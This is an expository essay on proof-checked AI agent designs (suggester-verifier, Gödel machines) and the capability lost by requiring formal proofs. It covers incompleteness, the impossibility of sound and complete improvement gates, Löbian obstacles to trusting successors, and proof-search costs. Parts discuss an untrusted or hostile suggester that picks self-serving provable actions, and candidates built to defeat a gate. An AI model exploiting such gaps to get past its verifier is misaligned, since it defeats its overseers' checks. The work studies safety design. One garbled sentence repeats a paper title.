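# Does requiring proofs waste the power of an agent's search component?

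## The design and the question it raises

The suggester-verifier architecture splits an AI agent's choice of action between two programs. The suggester, which is powerful but untrusted, searches for an action and a formal proof about that action. The verifier, which is small and trusted, only checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it follows its default behaviour, called the fallback policy.

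Fallenstein and Soares set out the design formally in their 2014 paper, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and the AGI-14 conference on artificial general intelligence accepted the paper that May, according to MIRI's *New paper*. The design is closely related to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement.

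This design is attractive because nobody has to understand the search. The check stays the same even if the suggester is opaque, full of bugs or hostile to its owners. But the agent can use only discoveries that come with a proof, so even an excellent plan is useless to it if the search program fails to prove anything about it. The question is how much of the suggester's strength the agent can still use under this rule.

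### How one decision runs

The formal setting is deliberately small. The agent makes one observation, $o$, from a finite set and takes one action, $a$, from another finite set. A policy is a function from observations to actions, and the fallback policy is written $\pi_{fb}$. The term "action" covers the internal state in which the agent ends up as well as outputs such as a command to a robot's arm, so rewriting its own code and leaving it alone both count as actions. A function $EU$ gives each pair of observation and action an expected utility between 0 and 1.

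Every proof is given within a theory, or formal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines this roughly as a system of axioms with rules of inference that generate new theorems. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so it can be checked mechanically. Fallenstein and Soares use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as their example of a theory $T$.

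A decision then goes like this:

1. The agent observes $o$ and runs the suggester on it.
2. The suggester returns either an error value or an action $a$ together with a supposed proof in $T$ of the target theorem, $EU(o,a) \geq EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$. In words: the proposed action has at least the expected utility of the fallback action.
3. The verifier checks that the proof is valid and that it proves exactly this statement.
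4. If the check succeeds, the agent takes action $a$. Otherwise it takes $\pi_{fb}(o)$.

The agent has a definition of $EU$ in the language of set theory but never computes the function. The suggester and the fallback policy, by contrast, must be programs that can run. A person can prove that $7^{1000}$ is larger than $6^{1000}$ without working out either number. Similarly, a proof can show which of two actions has the higher expected utility even when both values would take far too much computation to calculate. But the agent then learns only that one value is higher, not by how much.

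Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) reported on an attempt to build such an agent in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. They worked with Botworld, a simulated grid-like world in which robots can inspect, build, destroy and reprogram one another. They had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and a partial proof that the design was correct. They estimated that implementing a self-improving Botworld agent would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the software it builds on. That is a lot of work for a toy world, though much of it is needed because they also wanted the agent to replace itself with provably safe successors.

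### A floor under the agent's performance

The argument for the design's safety has two cases. If the agent takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as the fallback. If it takes some other action $a$, then $T$ contains a proof that $EU(o,a) \geq EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$, and the inequality holds if $T$ is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So with a sound $T$, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, as measured by $EU$.

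Nothing in this argument depends on how the suggester works or what it is trying to do. A current design has the same feature. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026)

The controller applies only steps that a trusted verifier has accepted. When the verifier rejects a proposal outright, a trusted component supplies a repair, which the verifier also checks before the controller executes it. The verifier checks feasibility (whether the step breaks a constraint) rather than expected utility, but the proof has the same structure and holds for any source of proposals.

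The guarantee does depend on two other things. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, and the conclusions of valid proofs must be true. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) distinguishes these requirements using the example of an operating system that installs a new version of itself only with a proof that the new version is safe. A bug in the checker can cause it to accept an invalid proof, while a false axiom can allow a valid proof of something false. For higher-order logic, the system used in the paper, a machine-checked theorem establishes that every provable statement is true in all models of the axioms. That theorem needs an assumption stronger than the logic itself, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

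The floor depends on the fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares suggest starting from "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. They adopt the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's goal of a general AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive", and use the check to make the agent "almost certainly not destructive". Whether the agent is also "probably beneficial" depends on the suggester, and no theorem covers that part.

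So the guarantee is compatible with almost any level of performance above the floor. If the suggester returns an error every time, the agent always falls back and the guarantee holds. It also holds for an agent that finds the best possible action every time. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a gate, meaning any procedure that accepts or rejects proposals. Over an endless run of proposed changes, the false acceptance rates must add up to a finite number, and the rates at which the gate accepts safe changes must add up to infinity. A gate that blocks everything meets only the first condition. The paper concerns gates with statistical error rates, but the point also applies to proofs.

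The verifier also compares each proposal only with the fallback, not with other proposals, so an action barely better than the fallback passes as easily as a much better one. This leaves the untrusted suggester to choose among the provable actions. A suggester with its own aims could propose whichever provable action served them best, and the verifier would accept it.

The design could require more, for instance a proof that the action beats the fallback by some margin. Kumar and Fallenstein mention a related idea, an agent that can ratchet up a minimum utility requirement. Requiring a margin keeps out mediocre proposals. But any proof that an action beats the fallback by a margin also yields a proof that it is at least as good, while the reverse often fails. The stricter requirement can therefore only shrink the set of actions that pass, and the agent may use the fallback more often.

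### Three ways to lose a good action

**A target theorem can be true and still have no proof in $T$.** By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). Suppose an action is worth 0.92 if a certain program runs forever and 0.10 if it ever stops, and the fallback is worth 0.50. If the program does run forever but $T$ cannot prove it, the action is worth 0.92 but its target theorem has no proof. More computing power would not make the theorem provable, though extra axioms might.

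In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this limit for gates that test whether one program improves on another. They call a gate sound if it never accepts a non-improvement and complete if it never rejects an improvement. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both.

**A proof exists, but the suggester does not find it in time.** An action is provable if its target theorem has a proof in $T$, whether or not anyone ever finds that proof. Suber explains in *Gödel's Proof* that formal systems of this kind have an effective test for whether something is a proof, but usually none for whether a statement is a theorem. The verifier only has to check a proof, while the suggester has to find one. A suggester could list all possible proofs in order of length and would eventually reach any proof that exists. But the search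 might take an astronomically long time, and it would never end if there were no proof. There is no general way to tell these two cases apart while the search is running. The agent falls back at the deadline in both cases, so a record of its decisions would not show whether a proof existed.

The proofs can be large even when the decision looks simple. In the Botworld project, the suggester's proof had to include an internal copy of Botworld, a utility function on its games and the logical machinery for trusting successors. Kumar and Fallenstein found that the running time of their existing software for this grew faster than linearly with the number of definitions. Better software, more time or a cleverer suggester can reduce this kind of loss.

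**The formal utility model understates the action's real value.** The function $EU$ contains essentially all of the agent's model of its environment. If that model rates a good action below the fallback, the target theorem is false, and a sound theory has no proof of it. The verifier is working as intended, so someone has to improve the model to recover the action; new axioms or a faster search won't help. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they defend its use because it suits reasoning about the source code of an agent's future versions.

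A model can also err in the other direction. If $EU$ overstates the value of a harmful action, a valid proof may admit that action, and the agent can then do worse in reality than its fallback. This is a failure of safety rather than a loss of strength, but it has the same origin. The floor is defined in terms of $EU$, so it protects people only as far as $EU$ matches the world.

### An example with four actions

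Suppose the fallback action has an expected utility of 0.50 and four other actions are better. These numbers are invented, and we assume for now that every value in the formal model is correct.

| Action | Expected utility | State of the proof | Can the agent take it? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | No proof exists | No |
| B | 0.85 | A proof exists but is too long to find | No |
| C | 0.70 | Proven | Yes |
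| D | 0.60 | Proven | Yes |
| Fallback | 0.50 | None needed | Yes |

The proof-restricted agent gets at most 0.70, a gain of 0.20 over the fallback. An agent free to take any action could have reached 0.92, a gain of 0.42, so the restricted agent gets at best a little under half of the possible gain. If the suggester offers D, the verifier accepts it, and the gain is only 0.10.

A faster search that found the proof for B would recover 0.15 of the missing 0.22, leaving the agent 0.07 short of the best action. A stronger theory with a short proof for A would recover all of it, even if the search still couldn't find B's proof. A stronger theory in which A had only a very long proof would recover nothing, because the search would fail to find that proof, as it now fails to find B's.

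The fallback rate is the share of decisions in which the agent uses its fallback because nothing passed the gate. In this example the rate is zero, yet the agent loses more than half the possible gain. A low rate shows that a suggestion usually passes the gate, but that suggestion may be much worse than the best one the suggester found. A high rate is also ambiguous, because an agent loses little by using a fallback that is already close to the best action.

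The formal model might be wrong about one action, still putting D's value at 0.60 when it is really 0.95. D has a proof, so the gate would let it through, but a suggester that relies on the model would propose C. If the model put D at 0.45 instead, the target theorem would be false and the agent could not take D.

The loss can be measured in utility or in optimization power, which is how far up the ranking of possible outcomes a search can reach. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed dividing the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of all possible outcomes, then taking the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction to get a measure in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes, where the fraction is 2/8 and the optimization power is two bits.

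For the five actions in the table, again assuming the formal model is correct, the measure gives about 2.3 bits for A and 0.7 bits for C. The agent therefore keeps about a third of the available optimization power but nearly half of the available gain in utility. The two measures can differ much more in a large space of actions. A search that reaches a one-in-a-million action has about 20 bits, and if the best action with a findable proof is only one in a thousand, about 10 bits remain. How much utility the agent loses depends on how much better the very best actions are than the merely good ones.

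In the example, the best actions are the hardest to prove anything about, but the design does not require this. If A had a short proof and C and D had none, an agent whose suggester proposed A would lose nothing. The loss depends on how often the actions a strong search would pick have short proofs, and the guarantee implies nothing about how often they do.

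## Good actions that have no proof

Schmidhuber (2003) acknowledged in *Gödel Machines* that a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, however much computing power it has. Later theorems show that a proof-based agent always loses some good actions, but they don't show that the lost actions are worth much.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver, which can be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, interacts with the environment from the beginning. Meanwhile, the proof searcher generates pairs, each containing a replacement program and a proof about it. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining lifetime.

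The target theorem states that switching immediately to the replacement program gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once the searcher proves this, the machine switches. The new program may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the code alone means continuing to search, so the utility of that choice already includes the value of any better replacement the machine might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore also proves that waiting isn't worthwhile. This is a much harder test than being better than doing nothing. Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes globally optimal, relative to the limits of what the machine can prove.

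Those limits come from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct pathological environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem. It would then keep its initial code for its whole life.

He wrote that these restrictions "should not worry us", because humans can't do much with a rewrite whose usefulness can't be proved either. This seems to underestimate humans, who often adopt new software because it passed its tests. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein similarly said that humans often know from experience that an algorithm works on many problems without having a full explanation of why. A rewrite with no proof from the machine's axioms may also have a proof from stronger axioms, which people are free to adopt.

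### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Moser and colleagues give a short proof that no gate can always reach a decision and be both sound and complete. In their proof, an agent is a program $p$, and its score $J(p)$ is 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1. Otherwise, including when it runs forever, the score is 0. The gate takes the current program $p$ and a candidate $q$, always halts, and either accepts or rejects $q$.

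Let $p$ be a program that just outputs 0. Now consider a candidate $q$ that does the following on input 0:

1. It runs the gate on the pair $(p,q)$, so the gate is judging $q$ itself.
2. If the gate accepts, $q$ outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, $q$ outputs 1.

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement and is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code, as $q$ does.

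Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953. Rice proved that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless every program has the property or none does. Once $p$ is fixed, "scores higher than $p$" is a property of this kind. The result therefore extends beyond the odd choice of score to any score that depends only on what a program computes and takes at least two comparable values, such as expected reward in a random environment. The newer proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and a suggester that could predict the gate might produce something like it.

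An agent only needs to find one good candidate, not classify them all. So Moser and colleagues also consider a searcher that can read the code of the program that generates the proposals, and that must return an improvement whenever there is one on the list. They prove that this is impossible too. In their construction, the first proposal outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and every other proposal is the old program $p$. If the searcher picks the first proposal, it gets a program that is not an improvement, and if it doesn't, it misses the only improvement.

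Randomness does not help either. Suppose the gate may flip coins and must accept each real improvement with probability at least 2/3 and anything else with probability at most 1/3. If the gate halts on every sequence of coin flips, it has only finitely many possible runs on a given input. A deterministic program could simulate them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out.

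Keeping the gate's code secret might stop a suggester from building the bad candidate, at least until the suggester has seen enough decisions to learn how the gate behaves. But the candidate exists even if no one can build it. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a computable procedure.

### What a proof gate misses

A gate that accepts only valid proofs from a sound theory is itself sound, so it cannot be complete. Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every pair $(p,q)$ that the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs. But no program can list every pair in which $q$ improves on $p$, because the old program $p$ may score 0 by running forever, and no finite amount of running it reveals this. If the gate missed only finitely many pairs, adding them to the first list would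 produce the second, which is impossible.

If $p$ halts and outputs 0, running it confirms its score. Any improvement $q$ must then halt and output 1, and the record of that run amounts to a proof. So with this score and this $p$, every true improvement is provable, including the self-referring candidate from the previous section. If the gate rejects that candidate, a proof that it is an improvement exists, but the gate stopped before anyone found it. Improvements have no proof at all only when the old program is itself hard to reason about.

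This is a reason to choose a simple fallback policy, but it is only a partial remedy, because richer scores also create unprovable candidates. For example, if the score depends on whether a program behaves correctly on every possible input, no finite set of runs can confirm that it does, and a good candidate may have no proof even when the fallback is trivial.

### What a time limit restores

The impossibility disappears if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, $L$, and the gate checks only a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then simulate each proposal for $L$ steps and return the first one that scores higher than the current program. It also needs a time limit for generating each proposal, or it could get stuck waiting for one. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always halts, never returns a proposal that fails to improve the bounded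 score, and finds one that improves it whenever one exists within the limits.

The self-referring candidate can't finish in time here, so it scores 0. It has to run the whole gate inside itself, and the gate takes more than $L$ steps because it simulates other programs for up to $L$ steps each. The limits don't have to be constants, as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

However, the bounded score may differ from the true one, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the two move in opposite directions. The programs face a set of tasks, and the true score is the number of tasks a program eventually gets right. The bounded score counts only the answers that arrive within the time limit. With six tasks, their construction gives the following four versions:

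| Version | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and breaks another. The gate accepts all three updates because the bounded score rises every time, and the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. This happens without an adversary or self-reference. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-evaluating the agent with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss.

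A proof would also expose it, without the wait. The slow answers come from code that idles for $L+1$ steps and then outputs 1, and it is easy to prove that this code eventually gives the right answer. A gate that required proofs about the true score would reject all three updates. The trade-off is that simulation can handle any candidate but misses everything after the time limit, while a proof can cover unlimited running time but is available only for some candidates.

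### Programs that people can verify when the system cannot

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a related limit, that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the paper, a system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if a group of people assume that it is accurate. It is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

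The simplest version of the proof concerns a deterministic system $A$ that always halts and judges whether other programs halt. A second program, $G$, runs $A$ on $G$'s own code. If $A$ outputs that $G$ halts, $G$ loops forever. If $A$ outputs anything else, $G$ halts at once. An accurate $A$ can't output that $G$ halts, because that output would make itself false. So $G$ does halt. Anyone who trusts $A$ to be accurate can conclude this, but $A$ has to output "don't know".

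This bears on Schmidhuber's remark that humans can't do much without a proof either. People can prove something about $G$ in a few lines that $A$ can never assert. But their proof assumes that $A$ is accurate, and they may be wrong about that. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general. Extending $A$ to give the right answer about $G$ would not solve the problem, because someone could write a new program that does to the extended system, $A'$, what $G$ did to $A$.

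The result also holds for the question of whether a program ever enters a harmful state, as long as $A$ always halts and doesn't enter such a state itself. It holds under a weaker standard than accuracy, too. Suppose that whenever $A$ says with some probability that a program halts, or that it doesn't, the true probability of that outcome is within 0.25 of that figure. There is still a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which $A$ always abstains.

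A version of this result also holds with time limits. For any limit $L$, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program for which, if we trust $A$, there is a short proof that it does not halt within $L$ steps. But $A$ must abstain unless it runs for almost $L$ steps itself. This is consistent with the result of Moser and colleagues, whose bounded gate works because it runs for longer than the candidates it checks.

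### Whether the lost candidates matter

Both papers describe their impossibility results as worst-case. Panigrahy and Sharan note that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they also speculate that problems that refer to the system itself may become plausible once systems are general-purpose. Moser and colleagues say their theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings.

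The theorems show that missed candidates exist, or how many there are, but they don't measure how much utility the agent loses. For example, the candidate that outputs 1 if the gate rejects it gets the same score as a one-line program that always outputs 1, and the one-line program's score is trivial to prove. An agent that misses the first program but adopts the second loses nothing. It could miss infinitely many candidates this way and still do as well as an agent without a gate, as long as each one had an equally good provable alternative.

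That defence works only when the agent can choose what to propose. An agent that has to judge a program written by someone else can't swap it for a simpler one.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, made a similar argument in 2013. He was commenting on a LessWrong forum post by Muehlhauser (2013), *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, which cited MIRI's work as an example of overlooked theoretical progress. MIRI had been studying how an agent could use proofs to keep its goals stable while rewriting itself. Steinhardt thought MIRI's concern with logical obstacles was misplaced, because researchers in program analysis routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable.

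He gave an example in which an agent wants to replace the function that chooses its actions, but requires that, from some point on, its utility will always be higher with the new function than with the old one. Whether this requirement holds is probably undecidable for arbitrary functions, but the agent can pick a new function that is easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and treat a move from one region to another as possible if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. Because this simplified model is finite, a standard algorithm can check whether the requirement holds in it. If it does, it also holds for the real system, because the model includes everything the real system can do, along with some things it can't.

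Steinhardt conceded that this method is fairly weak, because the extra moves in the model may cause the agent to reject a good function. He also mentioned a more general strategy, requiring a proof that each modification is safe. He accepted that this would exclude modifications that are safe but not provably safe, but said this didn't seem very restrictive to him. His main evidence was that such techniques had worked well on fairly complex systems.

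Another commenter, with experience in program analysis, objected that undecidability comes up all the time in that field. Researchers deal with it by designing languages and frameworks in which it can't arise, so they analyse only a subset of all programs. This supports Steinhardt's view that one can work around the problem, but it also shows that doing so takes effort and limits the available programs. Neither of them estimated how much an agent would lose. Engineers also write much of the code they verify to be easy to verify, and a powerful suggester's best ideas may not be.

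### Successors that rely on the same proofs

Fallenstein replied that Steinhardt had misunderstood the goal of the work. MIRI started by requiring a proof for each modification, but this requirement seemed to rule out building a successor that also acts on proofs, a modification the designers definitely want. The work was never an attempt to get around undecidability in general.

Suppose an agent uses the theory $T$ and considers building a successor with the same architecture and theory. The obvious way to justify the successor is the two-case argument that justified the original agent, which assumes that whatever $T$ proves is true. To use it, the agent would have to prove in $T$, for each relevant statement $\varphi$, that if $T$ proves $\varphi$ then $\varphi$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this only for statements it already proves. The agent would therefore have to work out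 for itself that the successor's actions were good, which defeats much of the purpose of building a smarter successor. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein pointed out to Steinhardt that the agent can't apply to its successor the same argument that people use to trust the first agent.

The Gödel machine has a further difficulty because its fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares explain that the machine can't prove its own theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, so its future self might happen to "prove" that the best possible policy is an improvement and adopt it. Because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any action is strictly better than staying as it is. Fallenstein and Soares show this for a version of the Gödel machine in their own simplified framework. If the result carries over to the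 original, the proof requirement would block far more than a few exotic rewrites.

Simply adding the axiom "whatever I prove is true" makes matters worse, because a theory with such an axiom about itself is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, so waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Here the obstacle blocks a bad action, since an agent that uses ordinary set theory can't make this argument and so presses the button.

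An agent can still justify some successors if it starts with a strong theory and gives each successor a slightly weaker one, which the stronger theory can prove trustworthy. But an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites this way. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can prove the next trustworthy, but only for statements of a limited form. One example is "Up to any given time, the AI does not destroy the world", provided the environment is computable. With some changes to how the agent adds up utility, the sequence lets it justify an unlimited number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares still consider the general problem open.

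How much an agent loses this way depends on how often it needs such successors and whether it needs proofs to approve them. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein argued that an AI that goes through billions of rewrites must have an extremely small chance of failure at each one. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough to give it a 99% chance of keeping its goals. Fallenstein knew of no way other than formal proof to become that confident about situations nobody can test in advance. Steinhardt had suggested martingales, a statistical tool that can bound the total probability of failure over very long periods by making failures occur together. Fallenstein thought this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps but would still require extreme confidence at most of them.

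The same interview suggests a way to limit the loss. An AI could recover from a mistake in image processing, so it might accept a new algorithm there because experience shows that it works. Fallenstein wanted much stricter standards for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the agent's goals. An agent built this way would lose unprovable improvements only in the parts of its code where it requires proof.

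Steinhardt was not persuaded. He found it unintuitive that human reasoning should run into Löb's theorem, and thought MIRI should support its case with concrete examples. Fallenstein could offer toy models but no realistic one, because nobody knew how to write down a general AI that operates in the real world. They left most of the technical points for a conversation in person. Steinhardt's argument seems right for ordinary changes to code, where an agent can usually look for a version that is easier to analyse. It is less convincing for successors, because a successor that the agent can analyse in full is unlikely to be much smarter than the agent.

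### When a proof about proofs is not enough

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes other cases in which an agent has something that looks as good as a proof but still can't act on it. The agent reasons in a formal system $S$ and is allowed to perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence $A$.

In one case, the agent builds an assistant that also reasons in $S$, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The agent then knows that $A$ is provable, but it can't conclude that $A$ is true without checking the assistant's proof line by line. In another case, the agent has a short proof that a proof of $A$ exists, but the proof of $A$ itself is astronomically long. The designers can easily fix both cases by changing the rules so that a proof of "$A$ is provable" also permits the action. A suggester-verifier agent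 could likewise accept a proof that the target theorem is provable, which would be just as safe if the theory is sound.

The fix fails when the agent can prove "$A$ is true or $A$ is provable" but can't prove either half separately. If $S$ is sound, $A$ is true in either case, so the agent ought to be able to act, but its rules don't permit it.

The sentence "$S$ is consistent" is an example. If $S$ is inconsistent, it proves everything, including its own consistency. So $S$ can prove that it is either consistent or able to prove its own consistency. But a sound $S$ can prove neither half of that statement. Gödel's second theorem rules out the first, and proving the second would amount to proving that $S$ is inconsistent. An agent that needs to know that its theory is consistent before it builds a successor could be in this position.

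Weaver's remedy is to add a predicate, "assertible", to the system. A sentence is assertible, roughly, if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The enlarged system has an axiom that if $A$ is true then $A$ is assertible, but it leaves out the reverse, which would lead to a contradiction. It can also prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The disjunction therefore implies that $A$ is assertible, whichever half is true, and the designers could let the agent act on that.

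Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The designers still have to trust that the original system is sound. The theorem also covers only sentences of arithmetic. Fallenstein and Soares state their target theorems in the language of set theory, so someone would have to extend Weaver's result before their agent could use it for every decision.

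## The cost of finding proofs

Even when a proof exists for an action, the agent can't take the action until the suggester finds the proof. This search can require an enormous amount of computation, although the verifier needs only a small, predictable amount to check the result. Some theorems seem to show that a search restricted to provable programs does almost as well as an unrestricted one. But these results depend partly on treating the computation needed for the proof search as a constant, and that constant is astronomically large.

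### Why checking is cheap and searching is not

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, estimated how long it takes to check a proof and to find one by going through all possible proofs in order of length. To check a proof, a program looks at each line $G$ that is not an axiom and searches for two earlier lines that justify it, $F$ and "if $F$ then $G$". Finding those lines takes time proportional to the length of the proof, $l$, and the proof has at most about $l$ lines, so the whole check takes about $l^2$ steps. But almost $2^{l+1}$ strings of up to $l$ bits could be the proof, and the search may have to check nearly all of them.

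Doubling the length of a proof makes checking it take about four times as long, while adding a single bit doubles the search time. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the check takes something like a million steps, and the search has to go through about $2 \times 10^{301}$ candidates.

Nobody looks for serious proofs this way. Mathematicians and theorem-proving programs abandon hopeless lines early, and a suggester could design an action with its proof in mind. But no one knows whether any method is fast for every theorem. Gödel raised this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which the logician Sam Buss discusses in a lecture, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (2021). Gödel asked how many steps the best possible machine would need to decide whether a formula has a proof of $n$ symbols. If the number grew only in proportion to $n$ or $n^2$, he wrote, a machine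 could take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. He thought growth that slow was quite possible.

Gödel's question is closely related to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, Buss (1995) proved that the number of steps can't grow more slowly than $n$, which leaves Gödel's hopeful case open. He argues against that case informally, reasoning that discovering mathematical truths is inherently hard for people and machines, even working together, and that some hard mathematical questions amount to asking whether a fairly short proof exists. So we have good reason to expect proof search to take a lot of computation in general, but nobody has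 proved that it must.

In the suggester-verifier design, the suggester has to find the proofs, which leaves it less time to look for better actions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which studies one language model questioning another, describes the same division of labour, in which the prover produces the whole argument and the verifier only confirms each step. A language model is a less reliable verifier than a mechanical proof checker because it may lack the knowledge to judge the steps. A proof checker can also stay small however hard the theorem is.

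### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's paper describes an algorithm, $M$, that appears to make the cost of the search disappear. Someone supplies a program $p^*$ that solves a problem correctly but perhaps slowly. $M$ looks for faster programs that provably give the same answers, and it works on the answer while it looks. It runs three processes side by side:

- **Process A** gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all proofs in order of length. Some proofs show that a program $p$ gives the same output as $p^*$ on every input and that its running time on an input $x$ is never more than $t_p(x)$. Whenever A finds one of these, it adds $p$ and its time bound to a list.
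- **Process B** gets another 10%. It computes the time bounds on the list for the actual input and keeps track of the program with the smallest one.
- **Process C** gets the remaining 80% and runs the program with the smallest known bound. It starts with $p^*$, which acts as a kind of fallback. C gives the program one step, then starts again with two, four, eight and so on, switching programs between rounds if B has found a better one. The first program to finish supplies the answer.

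Hutter proves that the running time of $M$, written $R_M(x)$, satisfies

$$R_M(x) \leq 5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,b_p(x) + c_p$$

for every program $p$ that has the required proof. The term $b_p(x)$ is the time needed to compute the bound $t_p(x)$, which is often very small compared with the running time of $p$. The numbers $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on $p$ but not on the input. The factor of 5 arises because C's repeated doubling can waste up to three quarters of its steps, and C has only 80% of the computing time.

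Suppose $p^*$ multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices by the standard method, which takes about $2n^3$ steps. If there is a method that takes about $n^2 \log n$ steps, and it has a proof, then $M$ comes within a factor of about five of that method's speed on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the method yet.

The cost of the proof search is in the constants:

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{l(p)+l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{l(proof)+1} \cdot O(l(proof)^2)$$

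Here $l$ is length in bits, and the constant $c_p$ covers the time that A needs to reach the proof. If the proof were only 100 bits long, or about twelve characters, $c_p$ would be about $10^{32}$ steps, even without the factor for checking each candidate. A computer doing a billion billion steps per second would need about three million years.

$M$ has to search for proofs only once if it keeps its list of programs, because process A does not depend on the input. An agent that makes many similar decisions could save effort in the same way by proving something general about a policy and then relying on it each time. Hutter also suggests that better theorem provers could reduce the constants.

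In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) claims to remove the huge additive constant. However, his algorithm checks only proofs whose length is at most the logarithm of its current time limit, so it can't find a proof of $l$ bits until the limit reaches $2^l$. His derivation assumes that the search finishes within the time bound of the program it finds. This assumption fails for any reasonably fast program with a long proof, and the search again takes time exponential in the proof's length.

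Another way to avoid searching for proofs is to check answers instead of programs. Leonid Levin's 1973 search method, on which Hutter's algorithm builds, runs all programs in parallel and tests their outputs. It needs no proofs about the programs, but it works only when answers are easy to test, such as the factors of a number. It can also be slower than the best program $p$ by a factor of about $2^{l(p)}$. An agent choosing an action usually can't test its choice beforehand, because testing it would mean taking the action.

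### Fast programs that have no proof

Hutter's guarantee compares $M$ only with provable programs. He considers this a weak restriction for well-specified problems, because people usually invent an algorithm together with a proof that it works. If a program has a proof of correctness but no good time bound, $M$ may be slower by the huge factor $5 + d_p$. He concedes that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems.

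Blum's speed-up theorem, from 1967, shows how much speed an agent can lose by requiring proofs. Some computable functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. The gap can be as large as we like. For example, the faster program might need only the square root of the number of steps the slower one takes.

Suppose $p^*$ computes a function of this kind and the theory is sound. $M$ also computes this function, so it has a rival $q$ that takes at most the square root of $M$'s time. If $q$ had a proof of correctness, $M$ would eventually be slower than $q$ by at most a constant factor. (The actual running time of $q$ can serve as the required time bound.) But $M$ is slower by much more than that, so $q$ has no proof, although it is correct. In turn, $q$ has a still faster rival, which has no proof for the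 same reason. A proof gate would therefore reject an endless series of correct programs, each vastly faster than the one before.

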